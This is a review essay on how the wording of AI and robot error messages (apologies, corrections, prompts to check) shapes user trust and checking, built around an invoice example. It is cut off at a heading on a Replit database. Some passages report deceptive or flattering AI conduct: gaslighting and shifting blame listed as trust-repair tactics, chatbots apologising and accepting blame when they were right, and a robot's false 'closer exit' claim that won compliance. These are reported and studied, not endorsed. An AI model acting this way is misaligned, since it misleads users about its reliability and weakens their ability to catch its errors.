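# How the wording of error messages from robots and AI systems affects trust and checking

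## What error messages say, and how trust and checking are measured

When a robot or an AI system gets something wrong, it usually produces a message, such as a corrected answer, an apology, an explanation or a request that the user look again. Researchers in human–computer interaction and human–robot interaction study how the wording of these messages changes what people think of a system and what they do with its next output. The subject has become more pressing with chatbots built on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a very large body of human writing. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who's Sorry Now* that these chatbots apologise a lot, both when they cannot answer a request and when a user points out a mistake. Wording is very easy to change, but a message that keeps people comfortable with a system could also leave them less likely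 to catch its next error.

Suppose an assistant reads a supplier's invoice and reports a total of £4,310. The true total is £4,130. Two digits have changed places, and a user who pays the reported sum overpays by £180. Once the mistake has come to light, the assistant could display any of these messages:

- Neutral correction: "The invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310."
- Apology: "I'm sorry, I got that wrong. The invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310."
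- Verification prompt: "The invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310. Please compare this with the total on the last page before you pay."
- Apology plus prompt: "I'm sorry, I got that wrong. The invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310. Please compare this with the total on the last page before you pay."

The user learns from the neutral correction that the old figure was wrong and what the new one is. The apology adds regret and an admission of fault, but no information about whether £4,130 is right. The verification prompt gives the user a task and a place to look, and it implies that the new figure could also be wrong. Some users may mainly notice the courtesy in the combined message, and others the instruction.

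All four contain the same correction. Ashktorab and colleagues also kept the correction the same when they compared three kinds of chatbot apology, so any difference in people's reactions had to come from the added words. In one scenario, the chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking. The "rote" version was "I'm sorry" and the right time. The "explanatory" version added that the chatbot had not allowed for the time zone, and the "empathic" version began "I'm so sorry" and mentioned the inconvenience. An explanatory apology for the invoice might be "I'm sorry. I swapped two digits when I copied the total." In every version of the experiment, a fictional user then accepted the correction and said thank you, whereas a real user could also open the invoice to check it.

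### The parts of an apology

Most lists of what goes into an apology come from research on people. Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, took six components from earlier work and presented them to participants, singly and in combination, alongside a story about broken trust. Apologies with more components did better, and some components mattered more than others. For the invoice, the six might look like this:

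| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Regret | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanation | "I swapped two digits when I copied the total." |
| Acceptance of responsibility | "The mistake was mine, not your supplier's." |
| Offer of repair | "I can change the payment form to £4,130." |
| Promise | "I will not mix up digits again." |
| Request for forgiveness | "Please forgive the mistake." |

The names vary a little. Lewicki calls the promise a "declaration of repentance", which Rice Business' *what makes a decent apology* explains as "it will never happen again". Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, divide an apology more finely, into twelve components.

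The explanation and the repair are the useful parts for someone who has a payment to make. If the assistant did swap digits while copying, the other figures it copied from the same invoice are worth checking. The promise is about future performance, and a system that does not learn from the correction has no way to keep it.

Researchers also use the word "apology" for different messages. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, had a drone express regret and explain its error, whereas the rote apology in Ashktorab's experiment contained regret and a correction but no explanation. Two studies of "apology" can therefore get different results because they tested different wording. A person's apology involves beliefs and intentions, which raises the question of whether software can apologise at all. Ashktorab and colleagues use a weaker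 test, counting words as an apology if they would be one when a person said them sincerely.

### Liking and trust

Likeability is how pleasant and friendly people find a system, apart from how competent they think it is. Researchers nearly always measure it with rating scales. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* has separate questions for liking a robot and for trusting it, because both might affect how people behave when the automation fails. Another approach is to show people two messages and ask which they prefer, as Ashktorab's experiment did with pairs of apologies and 162 participants. This kind of preference is close to liking, but it doesn't show whether people would believe what the system tells them next, such as a booking time.

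Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when it might fail. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) stress that trust matters only when there is uncertainty and something is at stake. A clerk with the invoice open on a second screen has little need to trust the assistant's total. Kohn and colleagues also distinguish the attitude of trust from the behaviour that may follow from it. Researchers can't observe the attitude directly, so they mostly ask people about it. One common checklist has people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale.

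Trust changes as people gain experience, which a single rating can't show. Kox and colleagues asked for ratings before the drone gave bad advice, after the bad advice, and after half of the participants had received an apology. Repeated ratings like these can show the effect of trust repair, which is anything a system does after an error to raise trust again.

A scale's label can be a poor guide to what it measures. Ashktorab and colleagues used three statements for each type of mistake: that the participant would be angry, would not use the chatbot again, and would trust it to answer correctly next time. Answers to the three were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items varies together, ranged from 0.59 to 0.66). The researchers therefore analysed only the statement about trusting the next answer, but they called it "future use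 intention", which suggests willingness to use the chatbot again.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a sociological objection to using the word "trust" for robots. A robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, and they cannot hold it to an obligation, so their relationship to it looks more like dependence on a tool. This is a serious philosophical objection, but most experimenters use "trust" in a less demanding sense, and their questionnaires are not meant to measure more than that.

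### Reliance and checking

Reliance is whether a person follows, adjusts or rejects an output, which researchers can count. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, participants worked with an aid that reported whether a bag contained a target item. The researchers computed "compliance" as the share of flagged bags that participants also rejected, and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, as the share of cleared bags that participants also cleared. If the aid flags 50 bags and the participant rejects 40 of them, compliance is 80%. This figure includes any bags in which the participant would have spotted the item without the aid.

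The trust people report can differ from how they behave. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites some work that found a strong relationship between trust ratings and behaviour and other work that found large gaps. The latter includes an experiment with a conversational assistant, after which the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

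Verification, or checking, means comparing an output with another source or with one's own work before using it. It is easy to confuse with reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what people do when an AI adviser gives a plausible but false answer, and it separates the two. It defines scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking, verification as checking the response against one or more other sources, and reliance as whether the response affects the person's decision. Attempting a check and finding the error are separate parts of verification, because a person can check and still miss the error.

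Suppose software gives four clerks the same wrong invoice total, £4,310. Amir never doubts the figure and pays. Beth thinks it looks high, but the invoice is deep in an email thread, so she pays anyway. Carl opens the invoice, checks the individual items but not the total, and pays. Dina dislikes software on principle and hands the job to a colleague without opening anything. The payment records contain three cases of reliance and one of rejection, but none of the four found the mistake. To find it, Amir needed a reason to doubt the figure, Beth needed a quicker way to reach the invoice, and Carl needed a pointer to the right line. Dina avoided the error by luck, since she would have rejected a correct total too.

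Most studies can't distinguish these people. Blanchard and colleagues tabulated 18 studies and marked which of the three constructs each one examined. By a count of their marks, all 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Six may be too high, because for one of those studies, an experiment on uncertain wording in medical search answers, they list the outcomes as self-reported reliance and the accuracy of people's answers. Researchers commonly change something that ought to raise doubt or encourage checking, record the final decision, and infer the steps in between.

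They also describe two ways people become sceptical. A person may notice something odd in the output, such as a total that exceeds the sum of its items, or may know that a category of content, such as numbers or citations, tends to contain errors. None of the studies varied the category of content, so it is still unknown whether people look more closely at numbers just because they are numbers.

Researchers can measure checking directly by logging whether someone clicks on a cited source, opens the original document or revises an answer. Blanchard and colleagues highlight a study in which Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's responses and recorded how 77 people used them for quizzes, summaries and trip plans. The people who relied on the false material most often pasted in whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading of the task. However, a logged click, like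 the one Carl's log would contain, shows only that someone tried to check.

Asking people whether they check is easier than observing them. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly daily users. About 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-check answers before acting on them. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01. The survey used only one question for each and did not observe behaviour, so it could easily have missed a weak link. Still, the result is a reason not to use trust scores as a measure of checking.

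Checking looks less common when researchers observe it directly. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people new to data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT, and the researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data. Some of those consisted of asking ChatGPT itself for its equations or method, which hardly counts under Blanchard's definition because the chatbot is not another source. Participants also reported little intention to verify, so in this study their questionnaire answers matched their behaviour. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how far people exaggerate their own care.

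### Weight of advice

Where the output is a number and the person starts with a number of their own, researchers can measure reliance on a continuous scale. The participant makes an estimate, sees the system's recommendation and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

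If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then settles on 120, the score is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5. The score would be 0 if they stayed at 100 and 1 if they adopted 140.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that measured reliance on advice depends on a person's first estimate. If the advice is 140 and the final answer is 138, a person who began at 100 relied heavily on the advice, with a weight of 0.95. The weight is only 0.33 for a person who began at 137, who was already close to 140 before seeing the advice.

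*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a person who starts at 139, sees 140 and settles on 142 gets a weight of 3 for a trivial adjustment. A mean ratio can also hide how a person uses advice. Love and colleagues give a typical mean of 0.3 for experiments of this kind, and point out that a person could reach it by ignoring the advice 70% of the time and adopting it whole the other 30%. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of blue and orange pixels. The most common behaviour was to average the advice with the first estimate, which the researchers could tell only because they had many trials from each person.

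The weight does not show whether a person checked anything before giving the second estimate. In the earlier example, a person could get a weight of 0.5 by splitting the difference without checking, or by recounting the evidence and getting 120. A weight of 1 could mean that the person copied the advice or confirmed it in a reference book. A weight of 0 could mean that the person stubbornly kept the first estimate or confirmed it with a careful check. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a record of what people did between the two estimates. The researcher also needs the true value to judge whether people were right to change their estimates.

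The measure works better for estimates than for invoices. Few clerks guess a total before they ask for it, and a clerk who paid £4,220 as a compromise between two figures would struggle to justify it.

### Calibration and the two ways of getting it wrong

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Trust can exceed reliability (overtrust) or fall short of it (undertrust). The corresponding behaviours are overreliance (following output that is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting output that is right). Kohn and colleagues use the older terms misuse and disuse, and connect both with reduced safety and efficiency.

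Overreliance gets more attention, but underreliance is also well documented. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people judged whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier and then saw an aid's verdict. The aid was more accurate than the participants, but they still preferred their own judgement. Love and colleagues also describe work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same one. This finding is directly relevant to error messages because each one draws the user's attention to a mistake.

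Researchers have to count both the wrong answers a user accepts and the right answers the user rejects. Suppose an assistant reads 100 invoices and gets 90 totals right. A user who accepts every total lets through all ten wrong ones and rejects no right ones. A user who rejects half the totals at random lets through about five wrong ones and rejects about 45 right ones. This user's overreliance is half the first user's, but they are no better at telling right totals from wrong ones. A user who checks each total against its invoice should catch nearly all ten errors and keep the other 90 totals, but will take longer.

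An error message that only makes users warier could lead them to reject outputs at random. Deliberately lowering trust, which researchers call trust dampening, makes sense only for users who trust the system more than its reliability warrants. Checking is still useful when trust is well calibrated. A user who correctly believes that nine in ten totals are right still has good reason to open an invoice for several thousand pounds before paying it.

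## The case for apologising

The case for apologising starts from underreliance. Suppose an assistant gets 90 in 100 invoice totals right, but a clerk catches one of its mistakes and starts typing every total by hand. If the clerk mistypes 15 in 100, more wrong totals go through than if the clerk had accepted everything the assistant produced. People who favour apologies think good systems often go to waste like this, because a single visible error can put someone off. They also think people respond to machines socially, so a machine that makes a mistake and moves on seems rude as well as unreliable. An apology softens that impression, and if it names the fault, the user also learns where the system is weak. They hope the clerk will then keep using the assistant and have a better idea of which totals to check.

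### From apologising computers to robots

The social part of the argument goes back to 1994, when Nass, Steuer and Tauber proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social habits to machines without deciding to. Between people, an apology can comfort the injured person, show that the offender knows the rules and intends to follow them, and explain what went wrong. Harland and colleagues call these functions affective, regulatory and informative, respectively. If people treat machines socially, a machine's apology might serve some of the same functions.

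Harland and colleagues list a few early references to the idea, including Tzeng's 2004 research on computers that apologise, but trace the foundational work on robots to Lee and colleagues in 2010. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2010 experiment, in which a robot brought the wrong drink and then either apologised, explaining that it had mistaken the drink for a Coke, or offered a free drink. The apology did better on politeness, competence, trust and willingness to return, while the free drink did better on satisfaction with the service. People who cared mostly about getting what they ordered were happiest with the free drink, but those who wanted a good relationship with the provider disliked it as much as getting nothing.

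Research has since grown quickly. Harland and colleagues found 85 publications from 2020 to 2023 that dealt directly with apologies by AI systems, 66 of which reported research with human participants. About a fifth appeared in marketing and hospitality venues, where the goal is often a satisfied customer. Researchers most often asked whether trust recovered, and many also measured satisfaction, liking or intention to use the system again. Harland and colleagues point to only one study, by Jensen and Khan, that scored whether people's trust matched what the system could do. This research therefore shows much more about whether apologies please users than about how they affect checking.

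Apologies can have benefits beyond pleasing people. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment by Fratczak and colleagues in an industrial setting, where a robot moved suddenly and collided with the person working with it. The researchers measured people's posture and task accuracy. When the robot apologised, people recovered faster and showed less stress at its later sudden movements. This helps someone with a job to finish, but being less startled by a robot that keeps moving suddenly is not obviously safer.

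### Abandoning a robot after one mistake

A simulated office fire provides better evidence that people give up on a machine after one error. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a small robot guide each participant through a virtual building to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or detoured through and around another room. A fire alarm then went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, follow the signs to a marked exit about as far away, or go back the way they had come.

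During the fire, 71% of the 56 people whose robot had gone straight to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 people whose robot had made a detour. The researchers had seen the same pattern in earlier simulations with more than 1,000 participants in total.

The people who left the robot did not necessarily make a bad choice. Across the whole experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow it took a marked exit that was just as close. The experiment shows how quickly people switch when a good alternative is in plain view. A clerk whose only alternative is to spend an afternoon typing might be more patient with a system's mistakes.

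Robinette and colleagues then tested whether a message in a speech bubble could regain people's trust after a robot had led them on a detour. Some participants saw the message as soon as they reached the meeting room, and others saw it during the alarm, when they had to choose an exit.

| When the message appeared | Message | Did significantly more people follow the robot than after a detour with no message? |
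|---|---|---|
| On arrival | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | No |
| On arrival | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | No |
| During the alarm | "I promise to be a better guide this time." | Yes |
| During the alarm | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | Yes |
| During the alarm | "This exit is closer." | Yes |
| During the alarm | An empty speech bubble | No |

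With the late apology or promise, people followed the robot about as often as if it had never made a mistake. Timing made this difference even though only a one-question survey and a short description of the fire separated the early and late messages. People had probably not forgotten the early messages, because the researchers analysed only participants who could later pick the robot's message out of nine options. The result for the empty bubble suggests that the late messages did more than draw attention to the robot.

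Robinette and colleagues conjecture that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas "this time" concerns a choice the person is already facing. They advise that a robot wait to address its mistake until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. Late promises worked significantly better than early ones (p = 0.003), but the difference between late and early apologies could have been chance (p = 0.089). Each message group had only 25 to 41 people.

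Waiting would also be bad advice when the user has not noticed the mistake. Anyone could see the detour, but a clerk who is about to overpay by £180 needs the right total immediately. The assistant could correct the figure at once and apologise with the next invoice. Robinette and colleagues did not test this combination.

The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one. The researchers note that participants did not try to confirm the claim, and they had little chance to in the 30 seconds they were given. So even a false message can persuade people to trust a robot again. These results came from tests on a screen, however, and people were much more willing to follow a faulty robot in a later evacuation experiment in a real building.

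### Sincerity and blame

The content of an apology matters too. Mahmood and colleagues asked 37 people, most of them young women, to shop with five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood one item with an ambiguous name, such as a "bow", which could be for hair or for archery. When the participant reported the mistake, the assistant offered to try again and found the right item. Four of the five assistants also apologised, in either a serious or a casual tone, and either accepted the blame or shifted it to the engineering team.

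The assistant that apologised seriously and accepted blame was the most successful. It scored 4.26 for likeability on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for the assistant that did not apologise and 3.49 to 3.68 for the other three that did. People also thought it more intelligent than the others that apologised. They were less willing to use an assistant in future if it apologised seriously but shifted blame (3.24) than if it did not apologise (3.81). Mahmood and colleagues conclude that a bad apology can be worse than none.

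Their results are less encouraging about what a good apology adds. The best apology scored significantly higher than no apology on likeability, but not on satisfaction, perceived intelligence or willingness to use the assistant. With 37 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but willingness to use the assistant matters most to someone who wants apologies to keep users from leaving.

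The wording also makes it hard to tell why blame mattered. The assistants that accepted blame gave a specific, believable reason, that several items matched the keyword. Those that shifted it guessed that the engineers "must have made an error" in an update. People may have preferred the better explanation as much as the acceptance of fault. Accepting blame also does not always work best. In an experiment by Kim and Song, which Harland and colleagues review, a human-like agent repaired trust better when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent repaired it better when it blamed something external.

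Harland and colleagues report Kureha's moral argument that AI systems should not apologise, because their apologies direct responsibility away from the people who made them. Harland and colleagues reply that nobody may have controlled or foreseen what a highly autonomous system did, and that users can tell a system's mistake from a company's misconduct. This reply is less convincing for software that reads invoices, because its makers can usually find and fix the fault. A message such as "I confused the two items" is harmless as long as the user knows whom to contact if the error keeps happening.

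Mahmood's participants could open the shopping cart at any time to see what the assistant had added. The researchers could have used this to measure checking, but they did not report whether people opened the cart more or less often after an apology. In five of the 185 trials, people failed to identify the error correctly, and the researchers treated these trials as missing data.

### Naming the fault

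An explanation can show people what to check, such as items with ambiguous names, but only if it gives some information about the error. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kraus and colleagues compared three explanations. "Something went wrong" did no better than no explanation. "I was confused for a moment" did significantly worse, and "my sensor information was unclear" did better on trust, liking, acceptance and intention to use. Harland and colleagues also cite work by Albayram and colleagues in which apologies reduced both overreliance and frustration. This is some of the best support for the view that an apology can keep people on good terms with a system without making them too trusting. However, Harland and colleagues warn that good feeling without information may inflate expectations and lead to overtrust.

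People also tend to like explanations. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of apologies, participants preferred explanatory ones overall and liked rote ones least, though the ranking depended on the error. Besides the wrong booking time, participants saw one chatbot suggest nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, and another invent a journal article.

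| Error | Order of preference | Which differences were significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

In the bias case, the explanatory apology mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. The empathic version acknowledged that a biased recommendation can unfairly limit people's choices. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot tended to prefer explanatory ones. The most common reason by far for choosing a rote apology (61%) was that it was short and direct.

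About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only about 7% said it would help them in future interactions, the benefit that matters most for oversight.

For the invented article, the result closest to a clear preference favoured the explanatory apology over the rote one (p = 0.040), but it missed the stricter threshold of 0.017 that the researchers used because they were making three comparisons. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented article than after a wrong time. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have little experience of this kind of mistake from other people, who rarely apologise when caught making up an easily disproved source. They also suggest that the mistake makes people doubt whether anything the chatbot says has a basis, a doubt that its tone cannot resolve.

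The explanatory apology for the invented article was close to a warning. The chatbot admitted that it produced answers from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", and then offered another reference, which a careful reader would also check. Alice, the fictional user, had looked up the first article and found that it did not exist, but she accepted the second straight away. The experiment had no version without an apology, so it shows which apology people prefer but not whether they want one.

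Chatbot apologies are also unreliable as information because, as Ashktorab and colleagues observe, current chatbots readily accept blame for anything the user dislikes. A clerk who wrongly disputes a correct total could get the same apology as a clerk who has found a real error. Harland and colleagues argue that to apologise properly, a system must be able to attribute the fault, explain its cause, change its behaviour, and detect the mistake if nobody reports it, but a language model can produce a fluent apology without doing any of this.

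### Who should deliver the correction

When the user has not noticed a mistake, the developer has to decide where the correction should come from. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) built a friendly chatbot named Drew, which talked with people about their day and their favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, a webpage or an "expert" chatbot named Dr. Kerry.

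All three corrections worked about equally well. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim fell by 2.79 points when Drew delivered the correction, 3.00 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.61 with the webpage, and these differences could easily have been due to chance. But people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself, giving it 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the webpage's. The ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a good reason to let the chatbot deliver the correction.

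Sen and Lee go further and claim that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But every participant had heard a false claim, and they rated credibility only after the correction. The study therefore can't show how far trust had fallen or whether it recovered. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, but their statistics imply they analysed 102. They varied who gave the correction and did not test whether adding regret made any difference.

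Participants who heard the correction from Drew often called it honest. One took it as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources", and another now trusted Drew's statements more. But the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so Drew had not learned anything. One correction about spinach is also weak evidence about the rest of Drew's nutritional advice.

Rapport seemed to make the correction more persuasive. Among people who heard it from Drew, those who had disclosed more about themselves tended to change their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). This link was absent when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport partly for this reason. But rapport could also make a false claim more persuasive, and one participant in the webpage group suspected that Drew had seemed credible only because he was so pleasant. The conversation ended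 with the correction, so the study did not test whether people would check what Drew said afterwards.

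## The case for prompting users to check

A clerk who finds a £180 mistake in an AI assistant's invoice total has reason to expect more mistakes. People who favour verification prompts want the clerk to remember that, because they want users' trust to match the system's reliability, even if that means less trust. An apology could reassure the clerk without making the assistant any more reliable, and so remove a justified doubt. A prompt to compare the new total with the invoice preserves that doubt and gives the clerk a way to resolve it.

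### What one error should do to trust

A small calculation shows how far trust ought to fall. Suppose the clerk starts with no idea how reliable the assistant is, then checks 18 totals and finds 17 right and one wrong. Statisticians often describe a belief like this with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Here a is the number of right answers plus one, and b is the number of wrong answers plus one. The extra ones represent the starting point, at which the clerk thought every level of reliability equally likely. The clerk's belief is now Beta(18, 2), and its mean, a / (a + b), is the chance that the next total will be right. If the next total turns out to be wrong, b rises from 2 to 3:

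before the error: 18 / (18 + 2) = 0.90

after the error: 18 / (18 + 3) ≈ 0.86

The clerk should now expect about 14 wrong totals in the next hundred instead of 10. If the assistant apologises and the clerk's trust returns to 0.90, the clerk trusts it too much, because an apology doesn't count as a correct total. The assistant would need to get nine totals right in a row to bring the mean back to 0.90 (27/30). A clerk who opens the invoice whenever the risk of an error is above one in eight would check the next total with trust at 0.86 but not at 0.90.

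A message can justify higher trust if it reports that the cause of an error has been fixed. Suppose the assistant's maker traced the error to a faulty copying step and replaced that step. A clerk who believes the report can leave the error out of the count and return to 0.90, or go up to about 0.95 (18/19) if the same step also caused the earlier mistake. In the first case, a clerk who thinks the report has an even chance of being true should end up halfway between 0.86 and 0.90.

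The same arithmetic can support the case for apologies. A clerk whose trust drops to 0.60 after one error has reacted as if ten totals in a row had been wrong (18/30), so an apology that raises it to 0.86 makes it more accurate. One error also matters less after a long record. With Beta(180, 20), which has the same mean of 0.90, it lowers the mean by less than half a percentage point. The calculation therefore limits how much trust an apology should restore, and sometimes that limit is close to the user's original level of trust.

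The calculation also assumes that the clerk knows which totals were right. A clerk who pays without opening the invoices will count every unnoticed error as a success. If two of the 17 "right" totals were actually wrong, the mean after the latest error should be 0.76 (16/21), not 0.86. This is another reason to prompt users to check, because people who never check have little basis for any particular level of trust.

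### How readily people follow wrong answers

Prompts are most useful if people tend to trust AI systems too much. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, provide striking evidence that they do. They gave 359 people seven reasoning questions, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

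In this experiment, 238 of the participants could consult a chatbot while they worked, and the other 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

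| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

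The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot caused people's mistakes. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. Some participants counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes questions people answered without consulting the chatbot. A system that is wrong half the time is also much worse than most people would expect, and nobody warned the participants.

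Participants in this experiment also had no way of finding out that the chatbot had made a mistake, so the results are not direct evidence about apologies or prompts. A later experiment in the same paper is more relevant. Participants received feedback on each question and were paid for each correct answer, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Learning about errors was apparently not enough to make them catch all the later ones. Someone who wants users to check would see this as a reason to ask them directly, but separate evidence is needed on whether such requests work.

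### Lowering trust on purpose

Trust dampening, which means lowering trust when it is too high, is a more general idea than asking people to check. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea from John Gottman's research on couples. Gottman followed couples' moment-to-moment interactions over long periods and identified ways to dampen trust and to repair it when it was too low. De Visser and colleagues propose that robots working with people over months or years should do both.

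In their theory, a robot tries to predict when it will fall short of what its human teammate expects. There are four possible outcomes:

| What the robot predicts | What happens | What the theory recommends or expects |
|---|---|---|
| It will fall short | It does | The robot lowers expectations in advance and can refer back to the warning |
| It will fall short | It does not | The warning was unnecessary, and such warnings may reduce trust over time |
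| It will do as expected | It falls short | This is when the robot most needs to repair trust |
| It will do as expected | It does | The robot needs no special message |

Methods for dampening trust include warning about poor conditions, expressing low confidence, stating limitations and asking for help. Besides these advance warnings, de Visser and colleagues recommend dampening trust after a mistake that the user has not noticed and after a lucky guess. For example, an invoice assistant might correctly guess a badly blurred total. If the clerk saw only the correct answer, they would trust the assistant more. A message saying that the scan was hard to read would be more useful.

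The theory also supports apologies in some cases. When a robot makes a mistake it did not predict and its teammate loses trust, de Visser and colleagues recommend repair in proportion to the damage, and an apology is the first method they list. Their list also includes blaming someone else and insisting that no error occurred, which they label "gas-lighting". These are on the list because they might raise trust, whether or not the user should trust the robot more.

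De Visser and colleagues classify ways for users to verify a system's work under transparency, which they expect to help with both repair and dampening. The invoice prompt, "Please compare this with the total on the last page", fits this account. It could lower a clerk's trust slightly, but if the totals match, the clerk has a good reason to trust the assistant more. De Visser and colleagues present a theory and ten propositions for other researchers to test, not experimental evidence. They deliberately leave open how to measure trust.

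### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Ashktorab and colleagues set aside the question of whether software can really apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that current chatbots cannot, and that designers should be wary of making them sound as if they can. They place rote apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold, at one extreme. At the other is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which someone responsible for a wrong admits the facts, accepts blame, feels regret and commits to doing better. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology and treats them as an ideal that many real apologies miss.

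Their argument that a chatbot's apology is never more than rote has three main parts:

- An apology is an action as well as a statement. Like an umpire's call, it needs someone with the right standing to make it, so a chatbot that could make true statements still might not be able to apologise.
- An apology expresses the speaker's attitude to the speaker's own conduct. A chatbot produces the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and repeating other people's first-person language does not give it beliefs about itself.
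- A person who accepts an apology assumes that the other party is accountable and can commit to behaving differently. Many chatbots keep nothing once a conversation is closed, and even if a chatbot does better later, this does not show that it had resolved to.

The first two parts depend on disputed views about what chatbots are. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think language models have states that resemble beliefs. The third part matters more to someone deciding whether to check an invoice, because it concerns what the chatbot will do next. It is weaker for chatbots that carry information between conversations, and within a single conversation, where the earlier correction is still in the chatbot's input and can affect its answers.

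Ashktorab and colleagues observed that chatbots readily accept blame, and Magnus and colleagues give an example. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. The user did not say what the answer was, but Copilot apologised, said that the user's trust was important, and then asked what the topic had been.

A possible reply is that users can treat the words as a useful pretence. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of make-believe. People can find a star by looking above Orion's belt without thinking that a hunter lives in the sky. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's output as a claim about the world and decide whether to believe it, without thinking that the chatbot believes anything. Perhaps users could treat its apologies in the same way.

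Magnus and colleagues accept this account of claims for the sake of argument but reject it for apologies. Pretending that "the total is £4,130" is someone's claim directs the clerk to the invoice, where the clerk can check the total. Pretending that "I'm sorry" is someone's apology only leads the clerk to imagine things about the chatbot, such as remorse. They compare this with a child who climbs on a couch and pretends it is a fire engine. The child is interested in the imagined fire engine.

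This answer overlooks that the clerk has good reason to be interested in the chatbot, since it will read the next invoice too. When a colleague apologises, the clerk can reasonably expect more care next time because remorse tends to make people careful, but a chatbot's imagined remorse predicts nothing. If chatbots apologise as often when a fault remains as when someone has fixed it, the apology is no evidence of a fix, and the clerk should stay at 0.86. Pretending the chatbot is sorry may still make a frustrating correction easier to take, but that is no reason to trust the next total.

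Magnus and colleagues concede that better systems could make apologies informative. A chatbot might apologise more strongly for serious mistakes, refuse to apologise when it had been right, or give a credible sign that it would avoid similar errors. They allow that elaborate apologies might then be worth the risk of misleading people. Their objection to present designs is therefore partly practical, and a designer could address the practical part without settling whether a chatbot has beliefs.

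### The Replit database

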